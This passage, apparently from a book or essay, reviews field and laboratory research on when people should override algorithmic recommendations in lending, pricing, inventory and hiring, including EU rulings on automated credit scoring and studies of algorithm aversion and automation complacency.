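A loan officer who isn't allowed to override a score can sometimes change what goes into it. Suppose a bank requires a score of 200 for a loan and an applicant gets 196. The officer re-enters the applicant's living expenses as a lower figure, and the score rises to 201. The bank's records now show an applicant who passed and received a loan. In the table for the example bank, this loan is one of the 6,300 in the top left cell, where the model and the bank agreed.

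*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), by Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl, presents evidence of this from about 240,000 loan applications at a large European bank. The bank based its decisions on a score calculated from hard information, such as income and existing debts. Loan officers entered this information, and their pay depended partly on how much they lent. The bank's system kept every attempt at scoring an applicant, including those the officer later replaced, so the researchers could see what the final record left out.

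Officers made more scoring attempts when an applicant's first score fell short of the cut-off. When the bank moved its cut-off, the extra attempts shifted to applicants who fell short of the new one. Some of the changes were surely honest, since applicants forget about a second job or find a missing payslip. But honest corrections should make a score more accurate, and applicants with more attempts were more likely to default than their final scores implied. This suggests that officers were adjusting the inputs to get loans approved.

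Little wanted managers to have control over inputs. At this bank that control was harmful, because the officers had a reason to want a particular answer and knew from the cut-off how far they had to move the score.

This finding also complicates the supervisors' advice. If a bank restricts overrides but still pays officers for volume, some officers may alter the inputs instead, which is harder to detect. An open override at least leaves a record that the bank can check against repayments. US mortgage lenders have some protection because an underwriter verifies the income, rather than the loan officer who helped fill in the form. A bank can also keep a record of every scoring attempt, the kind of record that made this study possible.

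### A Chinese lender that brought people back

A small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, gave final lending decisions back to people after automating them, whereas organizations usually move toward less human involvement. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes three phases. Loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI system decided every application without human intervention. Since then, the AI has made recommendations and newly hired loan officers have made the final decisions.

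After Chinese regulators capped interest rates, the lender's AI could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the expected losses on their loans. It rejected so many applicants that the business could hardly grow. Management brought people back to find good borrowers among the rejected applicants, not because the AI had made bad loans.

The AI uses more than 20,000 variables, including credit records, spending and previous loans. It recommends approving or denying the loan and, in either case, proposes an amount, an interest rate and a term. A loan officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application before deciding.

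The AI had recommended denial for 60.9% of the loans that officers approved in 2024. Chen and colleagues had no data on the applications that officers turned down, so we can't calculate how often officers went against the AI's advice across all applications. Suppose officers approved 1,000 loans, 610 of them against the AI's advice, and never refused anyone the AI had accepted. The rate would be 6.1% if there were 10,000 applications and 30.5% if there were 2,000. Any refusals of applicants the AI had accepted would raise both figures.

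The comparable figure for the American mortgage lenders is 2.8%, the share of approved loans that the system had rejected. So the Chinese officers went against the model far more often, even when both figures are shares of approved loans. But they had been hired to do so, and the company judged them partly on how many loans they approved. The 61% reflects that assignment more than it reflects what people do when left alone with an AI's advice.

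Chen and colleagues also compared the profit from each loan with the estimated profit the company would have made on the AI's terms. On average, the officers' decisions reduced profit by about 0.5% of the money lent. The median effect was almost zero (0.02%), and the officers did better than the AI's terms on 52% of loans. Large losses on a minority of loans pulled the average down. After the researchers limited the most extreme values, the worst result was a loss of 27% of the money lent and the best was a gain of 11%.

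The officers' terms help explain the large losses. They lent 161,846 yuan on average at 14.5% interest, while the AI proposed 126,947 yuan at 18.2%. If the borrower draws the whole loan, the officers' average terms bring in about 23,500 yuan of interest a year, compared with 23,000 yuan on the AI's. The officers therefore put 27% more money at risk for about 2% more interest.

However, the 0.5% doesn't measure the cost of approving people whom the AI had rejected. Following the AI's advice would have meant not lending to them, but the calculation assumes that the AI would have lent a different amount on different terms, and that the borrower would have repaid the same proportion. The estimate therefore compares two sets of loan terms, and almost all of the variation it explains comes from the size of the loan. It may also make the officers look worse than they were, because some borrowers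 would have refused the AI's interest rates. Randomized studies in which only some lenders have the power to override can avoid this guesswork.

The study shows more clearly when officers helped. Their comments on their decisions often contained private information. One officer noted that a borrower's son was willing to share the interest payments, and another that the borrower in a pending lawsuit was the plaintiff. When the comments mentioned family support, the officers' effect on profit was better by about 0.9% of the money lent. Information about families and lawsuits was worth more when officers approved someone the AI had rejected, so at least some of those overrides were probably warranted.

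Other conditions made the officers' decisions worse. The effect of their decisions on profit was about 1.1 points lower when the borrower came from their home town, and 1.4 points lower when the borrower also had loans elsewhere, which made the case more complicated. Decisions in the last working hour of a Friday were about 0.6 points worse. Officers who had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, a count the company displayed on a large screen, also did worse.

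In July 2024 the company began to weight the default rate on an officer's past loans as heavily as the number of approvals. After that, the home-town and Friday effects were no longer statistically detectable. The effects of complicated cases and tiredness grew, perhaps because officers were trying harder to judge each borrower. The pressure from the screen remained. Better incentives seem to have removed some bad reasons for approving a loan, but they didn't give officers more time or attention.

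### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union has considered what happens when lenders hardly ever depart from a score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. It explained its method in general terms but withheld the weight it gave each factor as a trade secret.

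The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. This is the same division of labor that Morse and Kimball described, with an outside company as the analyst.

In December 2023 the court ruled against SCHUFA on this point. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants with poor scores. The judges who ruled against SCHUFA were also concerned that, if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could demand an explanation from the lender, which didn't know how the score was calculated, but not from the agency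 that calculated it.

The judgment is based on who actually makes the decision and gives little weight to the lender's formal right to make it. Beer had made a similar point about analysts. An automated decision of this kind can be legal, but it needs a basis such as the applicant's explicit consent, necessity for a contract or a specific law, and the applicant must usually be able to get human intervention and contest the result.

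The court didn't say how much reliance is too much. Override counts alone can't show whether people really decide, so a lender that wants to show that they do would need evidence of what its officers check and whether they catch errors.

The ruling may also give European lenders a reason to override scores more often, since a court could find that they do so too rarely. The old American guidance gave banks the opposite incentive, because they had reason to fear that an examiner would find too many overrides. A European lender could respond by giving its officers more time and information, but it could also encourage a few token overrides, like the tiny changes in the forecasting records.

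In February 2025 the same EU court ruled in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency, that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated credit assessment. A company that claims some of this information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

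The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive set November 20, 2026 as the date its rules start to apply. When a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's ability to repay, the consumer can ask for human intervention, including an explanation and a review of the decision. This right applies even if the processing wasn't the only basis for the decision, so a lender can't avoid it by having an officer approve each score.

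In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed loosening the data protection rule itself. Under the proposal, a company could justify a fully automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

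## Field experiments that granted or removed the power to override

To estimate what the Chinese loan officers' decisions cost, Chen and colleagues had to assume that each borrower would have repaid the same proportion on the AI's terms. Company records almost never show what would have happened under a different decision. If a manager cuts the price of a coat from €100 to €70 and the store sells 40, the records show revenue of €2,800. At €100, the store might have sold 20 coats for €2,000 or 35 for €3,500, but the records don't show which. Forecasts are easier to judge because customers buy roughly the same amount whichever number the planner enters, so researchers can compare both the planner's and the model's forecasts with actual sales.

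*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on an automatic ordering system, found that store managers kept postponing orders the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. As with prices, a store's records don't show what would have happened without the override, such as how much the store would have sold if its manager had not postponed an order.

Comparing the decisions people changed with the ones they left alone doesn't help much in measuring the effect of overrides, because people choose what to change. A manager who discounts only slow-selling coats will have poor sales figures for them even if every discount was wise. Comparing companies doesn't help much either. Lenders that leave more to their staff's judgment also pay and organize them differently, as Costello, Down and Mehta point out in *Machine + Man* (2019), and most lending records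 omit the good borrowers who were turned away.

Random assignment avoids this problem. The company lets people make overrides as usual, then applies them only in randomly chosen stores, or to randomly chosen products, and follows the model in the rest. Both groups contain a similar mix of cases, including the ones people wanted to change, so any difference in profit beyond chance comes from the overrides. Researchers have also randomized who gets extra power to override, and whether a person or a machine handles a case from start to finish.

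### Spare parts

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran a trial of this kind with an American retailer of car parts. A car model has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, and a customer whose car won't start will go elsewhere rather than wait for a delivery. Demand for any one part is low, so stores sell through their stock only about once a year. The retailer built a tool that forecast demand for each part in each store, using local car registrations, the weather and past sales, and flagged the weakest products for removal. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations.

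According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), a retailer wanted to know whether its buyers overrode its analytic tool to protect their pride or because they had information the tool lacked. In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, some stores followed the buyers' overrides while a random selection of other stores followed the tool. Kesavan and Kushwaha report in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) that the overrides reduced profit by 5.77%.

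The buyers did much better with growth-stage products, meaning parts new to the market, where their overrides raised profit by more than 23%. The tool had almost no sales history for these parts, partly because dealerships handle repairs while a car is under warranty and buy the parts from the original manufacturers. The manufacturers therefore know which new parts are selling long before an independent retailer does. In interviews, the researchers learned that buyers and suppliers constantly discuss which new parts are selling.

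Most products were mature or declining, and the losses on them outweighed the gains on growth-stage parts. If growth-stage parts brought in 5% of profit, a 23% gain on them would add about 1.2% to the total, and overrides on the other parts must have cut profit there by about 7.3% to produce the overall loss of 5.77%. In that case, a retailer that followed its buyers on growth-stage parts and the tool on the rest would have earned about 1.2% more than one that always followed the tool. It would also have overridden the tool far less often than the buyers did.

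The "more than half" is a share of the products the tool flagged for removal, and those may be a small share of everything in the store. The trial also tested only one kind of override, keeping a product the tool had flagged. It can't show whether the buyers would have noticed a worthless product the tool had not flagged.

### Prices at Zalando

At the online fashion retailer Zalando, an algorithm sets prices by default. Each week it forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 discount levels, then picks the level that should earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Fixed limits prevent sudden changes and very deep discounts.

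Category managers can replace the algorithm's price with a lower one. Each is responsible for one category, such as men's tall boots, and categories contain about 39,000 products on average. Each discount they propose applies in every country. A pricing manager in each country then approves or rejects the proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products. The pricing managers check whether the overall level of discounts suits their country, but they approve individual overrides without checking them, in the same way that other managers approve a model's recommendations.

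Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, report that people set about 7% of daily prices, and that sales at those prices made up about 15% of revenue and 7% of profit. The products people had repriced earned less than half as much profit per euro of revenue as the others. The managers' prices may have caused this gap, or the managers may have picked products that were already selling poorly, so the company ran two experiments.

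In both experiments, the experimenters blocked the category managers' proposals for a random selection of products, so that the algorithm's price stood. They assigned similar products to the same group. Otherwise, a shopper who no longer found a discount on one pair of boots might have bought a similar pair that was still discounted, which would have distorted the comparison. The category managers didn't know the first experiment was taking place.

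The first experiment covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries over 15 days. To limit the risk to the business, it included only the half of overrides that Zalando expected to have the worst profit margins relative to the algorithm's prices. The second covered 650,000 products in eight countries over 13 days and blocked every override. The table shows how blocking affected the products that people had tried to reprice.

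| Overrides blocked | Unit sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: the half with the worst predictions | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | −39% | −38% | −13% (could be chance) |
| Second experiment: the half with the best predictions | −50% | −51% | −32% |
| Second experiment: the half with the worst predictions | −27% | −21% | +11% (could be chance) |

The 237% rise is smaller than it sounds, because these products were earning very little. By the researchers' measure, going from a loss of €100 to a profit of €137 is a 237% rise. When Huelden and colleagues split the first experiment's overrides into a better and a worse half, the products in one half were losing money on average at the managers' prices.

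The first experiment included only overrides that Zalando expected to fail, so it tested that prediction well but was a poor test of the managers' overrides in general. In the second experiment, blocking all overrides had no statistically clear effect on profit, with an uncertainty range from a fall of about 29% to a rise of about 4%. The overrides may well have been earning money overall, so this result doesn't show that they made no difference. Across the whole assortment, including products nobody had repriced, blocking had no clear effect on revenue or profit.

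Some of the harm from overrides probably came from managers using the same discount in every country. If a pair of boots sells well at €100 in one country but needs 40% off in another, a manager who applies 40% off in both gives up €40 on every pair sold in the first. Prices varied more between countries when the experiments blocked overrides, as one would expect if uniform discounts were part of the problem.

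Two weeks is a short time to judge a clearance discount. If unit sales fall by 65%, most of the clothes that would otherwise have sold are still in the warehouse when the experiment ends. The company may have to sell them later at an even lower price, which would make blocking look better than it was.

### A filter for human overrides

Huelden and colleagues suggest that Zalando block overrides with a poor predicted margin and allow the rest. Their second experiment implies that this would have raised profit on the repriced products by about 5%. Those products brought in 7% of the company's profit, so total profit would have risen by about 0.3%, though the true gain could be zero.

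The filter relies on the company's own forecasts to decide which corrections to accept, a weakness that matters more for oversight than for clothing. Suppose the forecasts wrongly predict that a style of coat will stay popular. A category manager who sees the fashion changing proposes a deep discount, but the filter blocks it because the coat is forecast to sell well without one. The filter should work well when the forecasts are roughly right, but when they are badly wrong, it would tend to reject the corrections Zalando needs most.

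The filter might still accept overrides for a reason that has little to do with private information. Huelden and colleagues believe that people added value partly by exceeding the limits set for the algorithm. In such cases, the company's forecast supports a deep discount that the algorithm isn't allowed to make, and a manager who independently proposes it gives the company some reason to relax the limit.

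### More discretion for lenders

Costello and colleagues gave people more power to override a model. They worked with Credit2B, which scores the business customers of suppliers that sell on credit. A neural network estimates how likely each customer is to pay on time and recommends a credit line, the most the supplier should lend. The loans carry no interest and suppliers renew them often, so the main decision is how much to lend.

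In late 2018, Credit2B gave a random half of 428 lenders a slider next to the recommended credit line. Credit2B told them to move the slider if they had expertise or private information about the customer. The other lenders saw only the recommendation. They could still depart from it, but many had to attach Credit2B's report to each loan for approval, and their employers restricted how far they could deviate.

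Moving the slider changed the credit line in the report itself, and Credit2B didn't save the slider's movements. An auditor who compared the loan with the final report could therefore have concluded that the lender had followed the model exactly, even if the lender had doubled the original recommendation. The researchers had to infer overrides by comparing the model's original credit line with the amount outstanding, which is an imperfect measure because a customer may have bought less than the line allowed.

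Before the experiment, the average gap between the recommended line and the amount lent was about 51% in both groups. It then grew about 18 percentage points more among lenders with the slider. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, which moved credit toward customers with lower scores without increasing total lending.

Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more for lenders with the slider than for the others. The improvement came only from very opaque borrowers, meaning private companies with no social media accounts. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private companies with a social media account. The researchers hadn't registered these subgroups in advance, which raises the risk of a chance finding. But in a separate statistical search, credit lines also changed most for private borrowers with little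 or no social media presence.

Lenders probably had private information about some of these customers. They were more likely to write comments about borrowers whose credit they changed a lot, and one comment recorded a customer's promise, "Rest assured, we will eventually pay you guys". Such a promise may be stronger evidence from a customer the supplier knows well than from a stranger.

Discretion made payment performance worse when several lenders were competing for the same borrower. The lenders may have accepted more risk to win sales, which the model didn't take into account. Orders grew by 68% more among lenders with the slider, but this figure is hard to interpret because it is very large for two months in which total lending didn't change, and it comes partly from the borrowers' own projections.

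### Replacing the underwriter

From 2013, a car lender in the United States randomly sent about 2 million loan applications either to human underwriters or to a machine that made the decision without them. About 140,000 loans resulted. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports that the machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' loans and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

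These are relative differences. Human underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% of the amount lent. The machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, and their default rate was 1.6 points lower. About 40% of the loans were still running, so the researchers estimated part of the profit, but the gap was almost the same (2.5 points) among the roughly 19,000 loans whose original terms had ended by the study's close. The machine also charged 0.44 points more interest on average. Lenders bid against each other for these loans, and one that charges a higher rate can lose the loan, so the profit per dollar lent doesn't by itself show which side earned more in total.

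The machine was a simple regression equation. Jansen and colleagues explain that it used the same kinds of facts as the human underwriters, who followed guidelines to sort borrowers into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. Two borrowers at opposite ends of a tier got the same rate from a person but different rates from the equation.

The underwriters also had a reason to bend the rules. The lender required an exception and a higher interest rate for loans above 125% of the car's value, so an underwriter who wanted to win bids could offer a risky borrower an attractive rate just below that line. Jansen and colleagues found that, after three years, the machine's loans just below the cut-off had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans. The officers who re-entered applicants' data at the large European bank were likewise responding to a cut-off and a reward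 for volume.

In this experiment, the machine's loans earned more per dollar lent than the underwriters' loans. But the underwriters weren't reviewing the machine's recommendations, so the experiment didn't measure overrides or show whether the lender would have gained from letting an underwriter change a few of the machine's decisions.

The supplier result also seems to conflict with the slider experiment. In that experiment, people did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk car loans but worse on complex ones, whereas the suppliers' judgment helped most with the borrowers who were hardest to assess. The difference is probably due to what each group knew. A supplier takes a customer's orders and may visit its premises, so the supplier can add plenty to a thin credit file. A car loan underwriter receives an application from a dealership and has little else to go on when the file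 is hard to interpret.

### Showing people the model's reasons

People can also improve on a model by noticing that its reasoning doesn't make sense. *The Power of Disagreement* reports a field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm worked together on loan applications. The researchers varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. Joint decisions were better than those made by either alone, but how much better depended on the condition.

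ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* describes the experiment as encouraging loan officers to evaluate the AI critically. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explains in the accompanying interview that this meant showing some evaluators which factors had driven the recommendation. This didn't make them disagree much more often, but it made their overrides more selective. The useful overrides came mainly when the factors contradicted each other or didn't fit the case. This is direct evidence that the quality of checking can change while the override rate hardly changes, as in the earlier example of two firms that both overrode 5% of recommendations.

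The algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from a small number of cases. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. The evaluators rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Evaluators who judged applications differently from the algorithm disagreed with it more, but this didn't improve the decisions. A bank therefore can't expect better results just from hiring people who think differently from its model.

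This kind of checking works only if the error shows up in the explanation. Suppose an algorithm approves an applicant while listing three recent missed payments among its main factors. An evaluator can see that something is wrong without knowing anything else about the applicant. But if the algorithm has learned from outdated data that a declining industry is safe, its explanation may be internally consistent, and the evaluator would need outside knowledge to object.

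### A banker's approval

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) also studied the customers who received the advice. A large German savings bank was considering a product that let customers invest in personal loans. A machine learning model produced advice on which loans to choose, and the bank's advisers had the final say. The advisers changed the kind of advice the bank gave but didn't lower its average quality.

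The researchers then invited customers visiting a branch to invest money provided for the experiment. Each customer made an initial choice, received advice and made a final choice. The researchers randomly assigned customers to receive advice from the AI alone, from an adviser working with the AI, or from an adviser working with the AI but with a label that mentioned only the adviser.

Customers followed the joint human-AI advice more closely than the AI's advice alone, especially for riskier investments, and were better off as a result. They followed it about equally closely whether or not the label mentioned the AI, so the reason probably wasn't a belief that a person and a machine do better together. A further online experiment supported this interpretation. People felt more emotional trust when a human was involved, and the researchers found no evidence that a belief in better advice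 explained the effect.

The customers could also override a recommendation, and the adviser's involvement made them less likely to do so. This helped them because the advice was sound. But if they trusted the advice because an adviser was present, and not because the adviser had checked it, they would probably have trusted it just as much if the adviser had simply approved it. An organization that adds a human approval step may therefore weaken later checks, even if the approver catches no errors.

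### Where overrides paid

These experiments used different models and measured different outcomes, but the spare-parts and slider results agree quite closely. Overrides helped when people had relevant information that the model lacked, such as a supplier's news about a new part or a long relationship with a customer. On ordinary products and well-documented borrowers, overrides lost money or made no difference. At Zalando, overrides based on good predictions earned money, but people's habit of setting one price for every country hurt their results, much as an old rule of thumb hurt those of Zara's managers.

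The case that overrides worked because of private information is still partly circular. The researchers didn't measure what each buyer or lender knew before each decision. They found that overrides worked in certain groups, then argued from interviews, written comments and earlier theory that people in those groups were likely to know more. The explanation is convincing for new car parts, where the researchers could describe how the news reached the buyers. It is less certain at Zalando, where people may instead have helped by going beyond the algorithm's limits.

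If the explanation is right, the best override rate depends on how many cases involve useful private information, and the average effect of overriding is a poor guide to any particular case. A company that saw only the 5.77% loss might ban overrides and lose the 23% gain on new parts.

### What profit and default rates leave out

Profit and default rates measure the quality of decisions while the model is working roughly as intended. They don't show whether the organization would notice if the model failed badly or began to pursue the wrong goal.

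One reason is that serious failures are rare and experiments are short. Suppose a pricing model makes a disastrous error about once every five years, each costing 20% of a year's profit, and human reviewers would prevent half of them. The reviewers would then save about 2% of profit per year on average. But a 12-month experiment has roughly an 80% chance of containing no such error, and a 13-day experiment has over a 99% chance. The results would usually include the profit lost to reviewers' overrides in ordinary weeks but not the profit saved by preventing a disaster. The 2% saving would not make up for a loss like the spare-parts retailer's 5.77%, though preventing larger or more frequent errors could.

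Lenders may have such risks in mind when they keep human underwriters. Khoei finds in *When Models Fail* that use of automated underwriting varies widely between and within lenders, even though earlier studies found that it performs better. She uses the COVID-19 pandemic to study how these systems perform when their data become much less reliable, a condition that a company can't easily create in an experiment.

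A model with the wrong goal poses a different problem, because the experiment may use that same goal to score the managers who override it. Suppose Zalando's algorithm raised prices on products that loyal customers buy, which increased profit that month but drove those customers away over the following year. A category manager who noticed and lowered the prices would reduce profit during a two-week experiment, so the correction would look like a mistake in the results. A filter based on predicted margins would block it.

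The slider experiment may contain a mild, real example. The model was built to predict late payment, but the suppliers also wanted to sell goods. Judged on late payment alone, lenders made worse decisions about the customers they were competing for, but some of those decisions may have been right for the suppliers.

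## Controlled experiments on how closely people check recommendations

A two-week pricing trial will probably contain no disastrous error for anyone to catch. In a controlled experiment, the researcher can decide how often the recommendations are wrong and knows which ones they are. The researcher can then measure two rates that company logs don't show, the share of wrong recommendations that people change (*h*) and the share of right recommendations that they change (*f*). The best-known experiments tested whether people are willing to rely on algorithms at all, without measuring either rate, and their results at first look contradictory.

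### Losing confidence in an algorithm

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, reported five studies with 2,367 participants. In one, 361 people played a business school admissions officer and used application data, such as test scores and work experience, to forecast how real students had ranked against their classmates. A statistical model made its own forecasts from the same data. Before the paid part, some participants saw how 15 of the model's forecasts compared with the true results, some saw this for their own forecasts, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for the next ten students.

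The model was off by 22 percentiles on average and the participants by 27, so choosing the model was the better option. But people who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. Average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own larger errors didn't reliably lower people's confidence in themselves. In another task, the participants' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and seeing the model's results still made people less likely to choose it.

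Dietvorst and colleagues called this *algorithm aversion*. It may explain some of the overrides in forecasting, where planners can see each month how far off the system was. But the participants had to accept or reject the model for all ten students at once, whereas a planner can change the forecasts that look wrong and keep the rest.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) let some people change a model's forecasts. They told 288 participants that the model, which predicted students' math scores, was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. In a second study, with 816 participants, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71% when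 they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles, 71% when the limit was 5 and 68% when it was 2.

With a 2-point limit, a participant can only raise the model's forecast from 52 to 54, even if the student's true figure is 70. People with this limit moved the forecasts by only 1.3 points on average. So participants accepted a system more readily when they had some formal authority over it, even if they could change very little.

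In these studies, relying on the model made participants' forecasts more accurate, because the model was better than they were. A company could probably use the same small concession to win acceptance for a poor model.

### Preferring an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a final estimate. The weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advice that they moved:

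weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who guesses that a man weighs 140 pounds, receives advice of 163 and settles on 150 has moved 10 of the 23 pounds toward the advice, giving it a weight of 43%. Everyone doing the same task received the same advice, and only its label varied.

| Task | Participants | Weight on advice from people | Weight on advice from an algorithm |
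|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 30% | 45% |
| Forecast songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 21% | 37% |
| Predict whether someone would find a date attractive | 286 | 26% | 38% |

The result surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the dating task, and on average the researchers expected people to favor the human advice by 14 points.

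People can prefer algorithms to other people and still rely on algorithms too little. In a further experiment with 671 participants, the algorithm averaged 314 people's estimates, so participants would have done best to adopt its answer almost entirely, but they gave it a weight of 34%. They gave the estimate of one randomly chosen person a weight of about 25%, when the best weight was about 50%.

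### Feedback, expertise and task

These findings are compatible, mostly because participants had seen different feedback. Participants in *Algorithm appreciation* hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, people who had seen no results also tended to prefer the model or were roughly indifferent. People react similarly to errors by generative AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people did diagram tasks with an AI that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. They used it less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy tasks didn't put them off significantly more than errors on hard ones.

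People's preference for an algorithm also depends on what they are comparing it with. Logg and colleagues asked 403 people, before they had seen any results, whose estimate should determine their bonus. Among those choosing between an algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between an algorithm and themselves. A manager reviewing a forecast is usually choosing between the algorithm and their own judgment, so some apparent dislike of algorithms may be confidence in that judgment.

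Expertise strengthens that confidence. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals, who make forecasts more often in their work. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. The evidence that this reluctance made them less accurate is weaker than the evidence for the reluctance itself, because there were only three forecasts, and on one of them the advice gave a 12% chance to an event that happened two days before the deadline.

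The task also affects people's confidence in their own judgment. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were less likely to choose the model when they could earn a bonus for landing within 20 percentiles of the truth, a target they felt they could hit without it. In an online crowd-counting study reported in Input's *researchers have found people trust algorithms over humans*, people favored the algorithm more as the crowds got larger. Personal taste may also matter. Logg and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on friends more than on software for book, film and joke recommendations, which is sensible if the friends know them well.

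The evidence so far shows how much people rely on algorithms, but not whether they can pick out bad recommendations. Testing that requires measuring their decisions on correct and incorrect recommendations separately.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters for an hour each, paying about $40 on average plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's math skills, so each decision had a right answer.

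Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always. Those with an AI were told roughly how accurate it was. All the recruiters practiced on 12 applications with feedback. The analysis covers the other 32, which came without feedback, and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

Dell'Acqua measured effort by the seconds recruiters spent on each application and by their clicks, since each part of an application had to be clicked open. Accuracy was the share of correct decisions. A second measure, from 1 to 10, also factored in the recruiters' confidence, so a confident mistake counted against them more than a hesitant one. The figures below come from the study's regression estimates.

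| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Accuracy score (1–10) | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time than those with the 75% AI, and Dell'Acqua concludes that better AI can make people less attentive. But recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, so the gap arose because the weaker AI made people work longer. The differences in clicks could be due to chance, so the extra ten seconds may have gone into thinking about a doubtful recommendation rather than reading more of the application.

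The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The two groups made almost the same share of correct decisions, and the difference on the 1–10 score is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this difference would replicate. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in the percentage. One AI was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other to have performed "well" and made "some". The experiment can't show which of these differences the recruiters responded to.

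Collins's more important point is that the 85% AI would have been right more often without the recruiters. Alone, it would have made 85 of 100 decisions correctly. The recruiters overrode it on about 26 and ended up with about 74 correct. Each decision was a yes or a no, so every override either fixed an error or created one, and the recruiters must have fixed about 8 errors and created about 18.

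On this estimate, the recruiters changed about half of the 15 wrong recommendations and about a fifth of the 85 right ones. That is selective override, and it still made the decisions worse. If all errors are equally costly, overrides improve accuracy only when

e × h > (1 − e) × f,

where *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong. With 15% wrong, people have to be 5.7 times as likely to change a wrong recommendation as a right one, and these recruiters were only about 2.4 times as likely. With 5% wrong, they would have to be 19 times as likely.

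The split between fixed and created errors is rough. The same arithmetic implies that recruiters with the 75% AI corrected about 24 of its 25 errors, which is hard to believe of people who got 28% of decisions wrong on their own. The estimates of how often they followed the AI may be wrong. The fall from 85% to 74% doesn't depend on those estimates.

Recruiters with the perfect AI knew that its recommendations were almost always correct, but they still rejected about 15% of them and were wrong each time. They would have done better to accept every recommendation without checking it. Paying attention helps only to the extent that people can tell which recommendations are wrong.

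### Automation complacency

Research on pilots and other operators has examined the opposite problem, in which people miss a machine's failures. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* gives the usual definition of complacency as monitoring an automated system less than one should, with worse performance as a result. It is hard to decide how much monitoring is enough. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a sensible superior leaves many good proposals unexamined, so one missed error doesn't prove that anyone was complacent.

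In an early experiment, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people completed four half-hour sessions in a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. People caught far fewer of the missed malfunctions when reliability was constant. This group included people whose routine was consistently unreliable, so the consistency of a routine's reliability seems to matter as well as its level.

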